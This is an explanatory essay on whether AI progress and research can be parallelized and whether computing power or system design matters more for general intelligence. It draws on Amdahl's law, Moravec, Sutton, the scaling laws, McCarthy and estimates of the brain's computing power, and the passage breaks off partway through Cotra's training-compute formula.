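# Can AI Progress Be Parallelized, and Does Raw Computing Power Matter for General Intelligence?

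## The two questions and the terms they need

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), general intelligence means the ability to learn and carry out nearly any intellectual task that a person can. Forecasters estimating when machines will have it, and how fast they will improve afterward, repeatedly face two questions. The first is how far developers can split AI systems, and the research behind them, into parts that run at the same time rather than step by step. The second is whether computing power ("compute") or the design of the system contributes more to achieving general intelligence. Design here means everything about a system other than the amount of compute and data: the architecture (how the parts of the model connect), the learning algorithm and the training method.

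Each of the two questions combines several separate questions, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from people answering different ones.

### What "parallelizable" and "matters" can mean

A job is parallelizable if dividing it among more processors or more workers finishes it sooner. In AI, the job might be a single training run. A developer trains a model by feeding it data in batches and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each batch. Thousands of chips can share the arithmetic for one batch, but the batches must be processed serially, one after another, because each adjustment starts from the result of the last.

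Or the job might be one chain of reasoning. A trained model working on a hard problem writes out its reasoning piece by piece, with later pieces building on earlier ones, so it is far from obvious that a hundred times as many chips would get it to the answer any sooner.

Or the job might be a whole research programme. Phil Trammell is an economist at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks and forecasts AI development. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts by contrasting research with manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. Extra researchers help only if they can take on different tasks and then combine the results. Trammell names two obstacles to this. Some computations in an experiment can't start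 until earlier ones finish, and researchers have to coordinate to avoid duplicate work and learn from one another's results. Trying every possible model by brute force would not get around these obstacles, because there are too many models. If a model has 10 trillion parameters of one bit each, there are 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

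The answers for these jobs can differ. A giant data center is some evidence that training runs parallelize well, but very little evidence that research does.

"Compute matters" is also ambiguous. It can mean that compute is necessary, so that below some amount no design, however clever, would produce general intelligence. It can mean that compute is sufficient, so that with enough of it, existing designs or simple ones that people would soon find would produce general intelligence. Or it can mean that more compute caused most of the progress so far, and perhaps will cause most of what is to come. A person who thinks that a brain's worth of processing is the minimum can still expect decades of searching for the right design. And compute could be the main cause of past progress without being necessary in the amounts that developers used, since some undiscovered design might have done the same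 with a thousandth of it. A chart on which larger models score higher is evidence for the causal claim over the range it covers, but it doesn't show whether compute is sufficient.

### Total work and serial depth

Computer scientists distinguish the amount of computing in a job from the minimum time the job must take. Blelloch and Maggs (1996), in *Parallel Algorithms*, define a method's work W as the total number of operations it performs, and its depth D (also called "serial depth") as the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. The ratio W/D is the method's parallelism, roughly the number of processors it can keep busy on average.

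Their example is addition. The usual way to add 1,024 numbers is to keep a running total. This takes 1,023 additions, and each one after the first needs the previous result. Work and depth are both 1,023, so the parallelism is 1 and a second processor would sit idle. The alternative is to add the numbers in pairs, all 512 pairs at once, then pair up the 512 sums, and so on. This still takes 1,023 additions, but in only 10 rounds, so the depth drops to 10 and the parallelism rises to about 102.

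With only N processors, the time is at least D, and also at least W/N because the processors have to do all the work between them. For example, sixteen processors could each add up 64 of the numbers in 63 steps, then combine their sixteen subtotals in 4 rounds, for a total of 67 steps instead of 1,023. Any processors beyond 512 would be idle.

Keeping a running total produced the depth of 1,023; the task itself didn't require it. Often, when people call a job serial, they know only that the familiar method is serial. Some tasks do seem to have no shallow method. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles can take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but a solver can fill many blanks independently in the easy puzzles, while each blank in the hard one depends on others. More processors speed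 up only the easy stack. Complexity theorists widely assume that such inherently serial problems exist, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues also object to the common practice in scaling papers of reporting compute as a single number, since that number would be the same for the easy stack and the hard puzzle.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's answer

Most jobs are a mixture: part of the job splits up and part of it does not. Amdahl's law gives the gain from extra processors in that case, and the derivation takes three lines. Let the whole job take one unit of time on one processor. Let s be the fraction of that time that goes to serial steps, and suppose that the remaining 1 − s divides perfectly. On N processors the serial steps still take s, and the rest takes (1 − s)/N. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

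speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of the job is serial, 1,000 processors give a speedup of 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or 19.6. As N grows, the second term approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/s, which is 20. A hundred processors give a speedup of 16.8, so adding any number of processors beyond that can raise it by only a little over 3.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) made the argument in a short paper with no equations. He observed that for about ten years, "housekeeping", the moving and managing of data, had made up about 40% of the instructions computers executed, and that it appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share to 20%, but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, to about 13%. Serial shares of 20% and 13% limit the speedup to 5 and about 7, hence his estimate of "five to seven times". He concluded that effort spent on parallel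 machines is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much.

Two decades later a team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors and measured speedups between 1,016 and 1,021. The serial fractions were 0.4 to 0.8 percent, and with those numbers Amdahl's formula gives only about 110 to 200. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explained the gap. Amdahl's formula holds the job fixed, and hardly anyone with a bigger machine does that. They use a finer grid or simulate more time steps, until the run takes about as long as before. The parallel part of the job grows with the machine, while the serial part (loading the program, input and output) stays roughly the same. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, then a single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N to do the enlarged job, and the speedup is

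scaled speedup = N − (N − 1)s′

The table compares the two formulas with a serial share of 5%.

| Processors | Amdahl: same job, 5% of the one-processor time is serial | Gustafson: larger job, 5% of the parallel machine's time is serial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 | 9,500 |

The Sandia result did not disprove a basic law of computing, although newspapers covered it as a breakthrough and, according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), suggested that it had. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson's serial percentage refers to the total time on the parallel machine, so it is a different quantity from Amdahl's. In the row for 1,000 processors, for example, the enlarged job would take one processor 950 units of time, of which only 0.05 units are serial. That is a serial fraction of about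 0.005%, and with that fraction Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950.

Which formula to use therefore depends on what the extra processors are for. A company that wants to train the same model in nine days instead of three months has a fixed job and faces Amdahl's limit. If it keeps to three months and trains a larger model on ten times as many chips, it is closer to Gustafson's case. AI developers have mostly done this. But Gustafson offered the constant serial part only as a first approximation, based on physical simulations. It may not hold elsewhere, since a larger training run may also need more sequential steps. Research can resemble either case. Twice as many researchers can study more questions in the same year, which is like Gustafson's larger job. But a result that requires five successive experiments is a fixed job, and its serial part largely determines how long it takes.

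### Compute and what it is for

The amount of compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point (a "floating-point operation"), and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The H800, an Nvidia chip that Chinese developers have used, has a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about a thousand trillion operations a second. Real training runs achieve much less than the peak rate because chips are idle while data reaches them. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips achieve 15 to 35 percent of their peak rate during the main phase of training.

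Developers use training compute to build a model, inference compute to run the finished model for users or for other work, and experiment compute to test research ideas. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took 9.6% of it. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest went to trial runs at various scales, generating training data with existing models, and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' shares of FLOP would probably be somewhat larger because experiments use chips less efficiently. OpenAI also uses compute for inference, and in 2025 it divided its total about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip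 Users explorer* (2026).

Sources use these labels differently, which can mislead readers. Press reports that Epoch AI collected put OpenAI's 2024 spending on "training compute" at $3 billion. That is several times what the final runs cost, so the phrase there must also cover a lot of experimentation.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in data quality as well as new algorithms as gains in this efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which puts hardware and methods on one scale.

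Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP. A year later it trains another with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, using improved methods that need a third of the compute to reach any given performance. The new model's effective compute is 3 × 5 × 10^25, or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The company would have needed that much compute, fifteen times the original amount, to match the new model's performance with the old methods.

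The factor of five is realistic. According to Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown about that much each year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 6. The factor of three is much less certain. It matches an often-cited estimate from 2024, but Epoch AI's more recent *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. Compute contributed more than methods if the factor is 3, but less if it is 10. Both values fall within that range, so the estimate doesn't settle which has been the main cause.

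Multiplying the two factors assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but the savings can grow with scale. Epoch AI describes small experiments in which the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older architecture at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. In such cases, part of the measured efficiency gain appears only because developers used more compute, so the contributions of the two factors can't be cleanly separated.

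Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. It can look like a huge gain in efficiency, but it requires a larger model that has already been trained, and it does not by itself let a developer go beyond the best existing model. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

### Why the two questions belong together

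Epoch AI lists the training run of xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One H800 running at its peak rate would take about 16,000 years to do that much computation, while a hundred thousand of them at 35% of their peak would take five and a half months. If compute is what matters, progress depends on getting many chips to work on one job at once, so the question about compute becomes a question about parallelism. The other way developers have scaled up is by training for longer, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers can't lengthen runs indefinitely, and once runs stop getting longer, growth in compute has to slow down or come from using still more chips in parallel.

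If design is what matters, progress depends on how fast people (or AI systems) can find better designs, which depends in turn on how much of the search can be done in parallel. Part of it parallelizes easily. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs a month the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Lee expects one Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Simultaneous runs can test many ideas at once, but an idea that needs twenty rounds of revision still needs twenty runs in a row. The search for designs also depends on compute, because experiments use chips.

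Four views recur in the debate. The roboticist Hans Moravec championed the view that general intelligence will arrive roughly when affordable machines match the brain's processing power, and that researchers will find the methods once the hardware exists. The computer scientist John McCarthy held that general intelligence requires new ideas, and that existing machines may already be fast enough. Other forecasters expect that once AI systems can do research, running many of them at once will speed it up, even if doubling their number less than doubles the pace. Models of progress use a "parallelization exponent", λ, below 1 to represent this loss. Critics of this view reply that research steps must be done in order, so additional researchers, human or artificial, soon end up waiting for results.

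A person can hold more than one of these views. Someone who thinks design comes first might expect general intelligence soon, because a million AI researchers would find the right design quickly, or late, because finding it takes a long sequence of experiments that more researchers can't shorten.

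## The view that computing power comes first

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford, trying to get a computer to judge distance from pairs of pictures, and the laboratory's machine was far too slow for the task. His advisor, John McCarthy, thought AI lacked new ideas, but Moravec decided it lacked computing power. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) makes the case at length, and later versions of the view mostly repeat some part of its argument.

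### Evolution, design effort and flight

Moravec begins with how intelligence evolved in animals. Vertebrates and mollusks both descend from a hydra-like creature with two layers of cells and a primitive net of nerves, and each line produced intelligent animals separately. He describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. The octopus probes the bowl, retreats to its hole several times, then grips the bowl and the cork with different arms and pulls. Birds do better than all mammals except the higher primates on some learning tests, using brain regions that mammals don't have. Moravec reasons that if blind trial and error produced intelligence several times, engineers should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

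This is decent evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on an unlikely arrangement found only in primates. But the shared ancestor already had neurons, so neurons may have been the hard part to evolve.

Moravec singles out computing power as what engineers lack because it can substitute for design effort. Finding the best possible arrangement of parts means searching a number of arrangements that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Designing in stages, with small assemblies first and larger ones made from them, is far quicker, but the result uses more parts and runs less efficiently. Anyone with spare hardware can therefore settle for a clumsy design that is easy to find. Programmers of the time faced the same choice. A program in interpreted Lisp, a high-level language, was easier to write than hand-tuned machine code but needed 10 to 100 times the computing power.

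He compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but achieving it with a weak engine was "heartbreakingly difficult", as in the case of Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft. With a strong enough engine, even a shingle would fly, and builders could improve the wings once they had some bad aeroplanes to learn from. In AI, he wrote, people already knew brute-force solutions to most problems but had no machines that could run them. They spent their time looking for methods that needed less computing power, often with no evidence that any existed. He blamed this partly on snobbery, since leading figures wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, and partly on a fear that admitting the shortage of computing power would make AI look impractical and reduce its funding.

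Moravec argued that computing power should come before design, because people will find the designs by experimenting on fast machines. He did not claim that design is unimportant.

### The estimate

To measure the shortage, Moravec compared human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. It cost about half a million dollars when new, according to Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. For the human side he needed three numbers:

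- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million pixels.
- The eye handles about ten images a second.
- The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, such as detecting edges. He took this to mean a thousand operations on every image.

Ten images times a thousand operations makes 10,000 operations a second, each covering a million pixels. On the PDP-10, one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million, took at least 10 seconds even in tightly written code. A million-pixel picture would therefore take 160 seconds, and the ratio is

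10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1,600,000

He then divided this by ten, because a computer can skip operations that a particular picture doesn't need, and rounded the result to 100,000. This estimate covered only vision. For the whole nervous system, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, and got about a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

The thousand operations per image is the weakest number here. Moravec assumed, with little evidence, that the deeper layers of the visual system compute as intensively as the retina. Even if his estimate was 100 times too high, the PDP-10 was still a thousand times too slow to see as people do, so the error would hardly weaken his complaint about the AI of 1976. But it would move a forecast by ten years, given his calculation that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years.

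### A million small computers

In 1976 a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000. A million of them, costing a billion dollars, would match a brain. Moravec expected the microprocessor to cut prices a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five, so that by 1986 the same power would cost a million dollars. But that power would be spread across a roomful of separate processors, and he had to get them to work on one job.

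His plan was to connect them through a sorting network designed by K. E. Batcher. Each processor sends out a message labelled with an address and a priority. Layers of simple two-input comparators sort all the messages at once, deliver the most urgent message addressed to each processor, and notify the senders whether their messages got through. Delay and cost per processor grow only with the square of the logarithm of the number of processors. He calculated that a message would cross a network of about a thousand processors in 2 microseconds and a network of a million in 6.

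Programs also had to split into parts that could run in parallel. Moravec sketched a version of Lisp in which different processors compute a function's inputs at the same time, passing parts of their work to others. For another language, Algol, he proposed a "parallel semicolon" to mark statements that can run in any order. But a fast network doesn't help with a step that needs the previous step's result, so his plan relied on most interesting programs branching widely enough to keep the processors busy.

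He later tried a machine of roughly this kind, and described the experience in a published exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, whose CM-2 computer linked 4,096 tiny processors in a grid. His program combined a robot's sensor readings into a map, which meant repeatedly realigning two grids of data. He tried half a dozen arrangements, but communication delays kept all of them to about 40 MIPS (million instructions per second), twice the speed of his desktop workstation. This doesn't refute his plan, because his sorting network would have avoided the CM-2's fixed grid. But it does show that a machine's total processing power can greatly overstate its performance on a particular job.

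### How the forecasts turned out

Moravec repeatedly pushed back his forecast of when the necessary hardware would arrive. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the mid-1970s he thought an Apollo-scale effort could produce it in about ten years. By the end of that decade he was predicting twenty years, in a supercomputer, and in the mid-1980s he expected it in a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. The Apollo-scale project never happened, and his estimate of the brain's computing power also rose, from one trillion operations a second to ten trillion and then, in the 1990s, to a hundred trillion.

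That last figure comes from Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, and Moravec predicted that home computers would have this before 2030. (Later estimates by other people vary widely.)

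This has held up well as a hardware forecast. The H800 chip's peak rate is about ten times his figure for a brain, although the units don't match exactly. But the H800 is a data-center chip that costs far more than the $1,000 he had in mind, so the part about home computers is still unsettled.

The amount of computation that training takes is more surprising. A brain working at Moravec's rate for twenty years would perform about 6 × 10^22 operations. The training run for Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 8,000 times as many. Moravec did expect factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers. Even so, either his figure for the brain is too low or today's training methods have a design shortcoming that makes them get much less out of each operation than a brain does.

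He also made a historical argument, which is the closest this view has to a natural experiment. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because the programs ran on ever cheaper machines. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) traces the decline from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. AI made poor progress in those thirty years. After 1990 the power per program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country.

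Hanson objected that Moravec's examples of progress following hardware (chess, image analysis, speech, handwriting) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed was the limit there. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, which Moravec's examples did not cover. Hanson also pointed out that if hardware sets the pace, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

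Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary machines reach human-level AI in year 20, when those machines become powerful enough. Five hundred researchers with twice the power each could do it in year 19, and 125 with eight times the power in year 17. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have enough power in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error. He granted that in extreme cases "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", and called computing power the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time. Hanson replied that the model lacked a formula for how discoveries depend on researchers and machines together. He noted that if adding researchers brought no loss of efficiency, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.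 Nobody proposes this, so even if computing power comes first, it matters how much of the remaining research people can do in parallel once they have the power.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, offers a more general argument than Moravec's, and it doesn't need an estimate of the brain. It has four premises and a recommendation:

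1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, researchers have massively more of it.
2. Most of them work as if the amount were fixed. In that case, building in human knowledge of the subject is one of the only ways to improve a system.
3. Such knowledge helps at first. Later the gains level off, and the knowledge tends to complicate the system in ways that make it worse at using more computation.
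4. Two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to go on improving however much computation they get.
5. Researchers should therefore build in only methods of discovery, and leave the discoveries to the machine.

The evidence for the third and fourth premises is historical. In chess, deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

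Sutton uses only four fields as evidence, and he doesn't look for fields where built-in knowledge kept its lead. His chess example also relied partly on human knowledge. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second, but according to Moravec it also had a large database of openings and endgames, and its builders tuned its scoring of positions with the help of grandmasters. Most of its computing power came from chips that people had designed only for chess, which did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, while its general-purpose part managed about 1,000 MIPS.

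### The scaling laws

A year after Sutton's essay, researchers put numbers on the fourth premise for language models. Such a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its "loss" is the average penalty for its predictions, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found in 2020 that, as long as model size and data kept pace, loss L fell with training compute C along a power law:

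L = (C₀/C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The returns are poor but regular, so a developer can estimate what a larger run will achieve before paying for it.

OpenAI's GPT-3, announced that May, was more than ten times as large as any earlier neural network. Gwern notes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that many people had expected such an increase to bring diminishing or negative returns, but that the benefits continued. The strong form of this hypothesis is that once developers have an architecture that scales, they need only train larger networks for more sophisticated behaviour to emerge.

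The law of 2020 also implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that this was a mistake. They fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla used a similar amount of compute, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.94. This reduction is almost a fifth of the gap between Gopher's loss and the 1.69 minimum. Chinchilla did perform better, and Brain Drip, a website that reviews the evidence on both sides, concludes that "the recipe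 mattered". It also cites Microsoft's later Phi model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and matched models ten times its size on reasoning tests after training on carefully selected synthetic text.

The scaling laws are limited as evidence that compute comes first, for two reasons. They predict loss, but neither formula specifies what loss would amount to general intelligence. Their constants also apply only to a particular design. The Transformer and the architecture before it follow different curves, which is why the Transformer's savings in compute grew with scale in the experiments that Epoch AI describes.

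### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Samuel Albanie, who works on evaluating AI models, calls his version the "Compute Theory of Everything". In *Reflections on 2025* (2025), he recalls spending months at Oxford designing specialized architectures for computer vision, until a simple system with far more training compute beat them in early 2021. He then found Moravec's papers, including a 1998 sentence he considers among the most consequential in the field, which states that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. He expects no plateau, because much larger computing clusters are due in the next few years. He also cites the evaluation group METR's measurements, in which the length of software task AI models can complete half the time rose from about five minutes in early 2024 to almost five hours in late 2025. Training methods also changed a good deal over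 those two years, so the trend doesn't show how much of the gain came from hardware. Replying in *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blogger accepts that enough compute is necessary but denies that it is sufficient, because language models are "a limited architecture".

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *Dario Amodei*, what the scaling hypothesis now amounts to. Amodei said he still believed the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" he had written about in 2017, which holds that clever new techniques don't matter very much and only a few things do. He recalled seven: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two related to numerical stability. He said that reinforcement learning shows the same regular gains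 as earlier training did, both in mathematics contests and in a wide variety of other tasks. He gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Anthropic depends on this view being roughly right, though Amodei evidently held it long before the company existed.

Only one of the seven items is the amount of compute. The objective and numerical stability are parts of the design, and a developer who got them wrong would waste the rest.

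### Does it follow that compute is what matters?

Sutton's lesson is advice about which designs to choose. In each of his examples, two groups worked in the same period and could buy the same computers, and the group whose method made better use of them won. The growth of computing therefore explains when that group pulled ahead, but not why it beat the other. Sutton writes that the change came when computation was plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use". *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) criticizes the popular version of his essay, "Scale Is All You Need", for leaving out the second condition.

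Finding methods that could make use of more computing power took work. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that many optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, fail at large scale. According to the paper, scaling became possible only with the optimizer Adam and its relatives, along with careful schedules for the size of the adjustments and software to run training on many chips. Other projects have had computing power without a good method. In the 1998 exchange, the computer scientist Wlodzislaw Duch cited the Fifth Generation project, which advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but from which "not much came out".

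The best answer for the compute-first view is that the winning methods were mostly simple and often old, so people were waiting for hardware. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with Patel, Sutton says that AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, was in a sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a much earlier backgammon program, with one additional innovation in how it searched. Moravec's forecast also supports this view. In 1998 he expected control systems more specialized than neural networks to work much better for robots, and he thought fast serial processors gave machines an advantage over the brain. The leading systems of the 2020s are instead neural networks running on thousands of chips in parallel. He was wrong about the design but roughly right about when the hardware would arrive and machines would begin to do impressive things, which is what one would expect if many designs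 work once there is enough computing power. However, this is only one forecast, and he had revised it several times.

Sutton and Amodei agree on the bitter lesson but disagree about language models. Sutton sees these models as partly a way of putting in human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson. Amodei expects the current approach, with reinforcement learning added, to get most or all of the way to general intelligence. Both approaches use enormous amounts of compute, so we can't tell from the lesson which of them is right. Sutton now calls it an observation about one 70-year period that needn't hold for the next.

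General methods also do not always produce general intelligence. The programs that won at chess and Go could do very little else. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson but still argues for specialized systems. It says that as computing power grows, people need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts how they fold, but the program still benefits from working only on proteins. Language models are the main evidence that computing power leads to generality, but Amodei attributes much of their generality to data. He told Patel that GPT-1, trained mostly on fiction, did not generalize well, and that generalization began when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from across the web.

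## The view that design comes first

Moravec dated his essay on raw power 12 May 1976, and his advisor, John McCarthy, had written a reply by the end of the month. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) doubted the essay's conclusions. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

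The first claim is that compute is not sufficient, and the second is that large amounts of it are not necessary. McCarthy then conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase that Moravec proposed. This is consistent with both claims, because someone can believe that an ideal program would run on a PDP-10 and still expect people to find a worse program first, on a faster machine.

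Hardware is now fast enough to test the first claim. AI programs of the period ran at about a million instructions a second, and a billion times that speed is roughly the peak rate of one H800 chip. The reasoning programs of 1976 would run very fast on an H800, but nobody expects them to become generally intelligent. McCarthy seems right about those programs, but it's less clear that he was right about "current ideas" in general, because researchers in 1976 already knew about simple neural networks, and today's systems descend from them. The second claim is much harder to test. Nobody has written a generally intelligent program for a 1976 computer, but that doesn't show that no such program exists.

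Moravec had written that people already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. McCarthy called this "simply false" and argued from Moravec's own estimates, which were 160 seconds for one operation on a million-pixel picture and a thousand operations for each picture. Fully processing one picture would therefore take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model of the PDP-10 would cut this to 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Anyone who knew a brute-force method for vision could therefore run it overnight to show that it worked.

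I find it hard to answer this well as a point about known methods. But Moravec also argued that people find methods by trial and error on fast machines, and a researcher who waits two days for each picture can't run many trials.

McCarthy also rejected the argument that neural networks must be a good design because animals have them. He thought the essay made this argument, though he allowed that he might have misread it. Evolution can reach only some of the possible designs, he wrote, so an engineer may have options that evolution did not. The same reasoning applies to estimates of the brain's computing power, since a designed system may need a different amount than an evolved brain uses.

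Moravec recalls that McCarthy wrote in many essays that AI was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In the exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), Moravec said that generations of students had learned this attitude, and listed it among the minor reasons why AI programs ran on such weak machines for thirty years.

### The Fifth Generation project

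Japan's Fifth Generation project came close to testing McCarthy's first claim. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry began it in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build parallel computers for AI. The engineers chose logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the machine derives conclusions from them. This method seemed to suit parallel hardware because a machine can work on many derivations at once. By 1992 the project had built working machines with hundreds of processors, but not the intelligent systems its planners had hoped for. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial computers had become fast enough that there was little demand for the special ones.

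The hardware worked, so the result counts against the idea that parallel processing power is enough by itself. It's a weak test of Moravec's view, though, because the machines were far slower than his estimate for a brain, and he too would have expected them to fall short. Supporters of Sutton's bitter lesson can also cite the case as support, because logic programming relies on people to supply the knowledge by writing rules, and more processors could only derive more conclusions from those rules.

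### How much computing a brain does

The modern argument about design mostly starts from estimates of the brain. The most thorough comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he relies on most multiplies three numbers:

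- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons.
- Each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals ("spikes") a second.
- Reproducing the effect of one spike at one synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP.

The low ends multiply to 10^13 FLOP/s and the high ends to 10^17. Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up the computing power they need to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gives this less weight, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. A third method uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set an upper limit. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that matching it requires more than 10^21.

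Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough with the right software, and he warns that this software may be very hard to create. A more efficient design might need far less computing power. His figures leave out two other things computers need, which are enough memory and the ability to move data in and out of it quickly.

In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10^17, more than the top of Carlsmith's main range. No AI system at the time came close to matching a person at all kinds of tasks. If Carlsmith's range is about right, the hardware to run such a system existed before anyone knew how to design one, which is roughly what McCarthy had said. The usual reply is that developers also need compute to train the system and didn't yet have enough.

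### Cotra's estimate of training compute

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to estimate how much training would take. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks how much compute people would need to train "transformative AI" with the methods of 2020. She has in mind AI that could raise the growth rate of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. She bases six estimates on different facts about biology, which she calls anchors. Four of them use the formula

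training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

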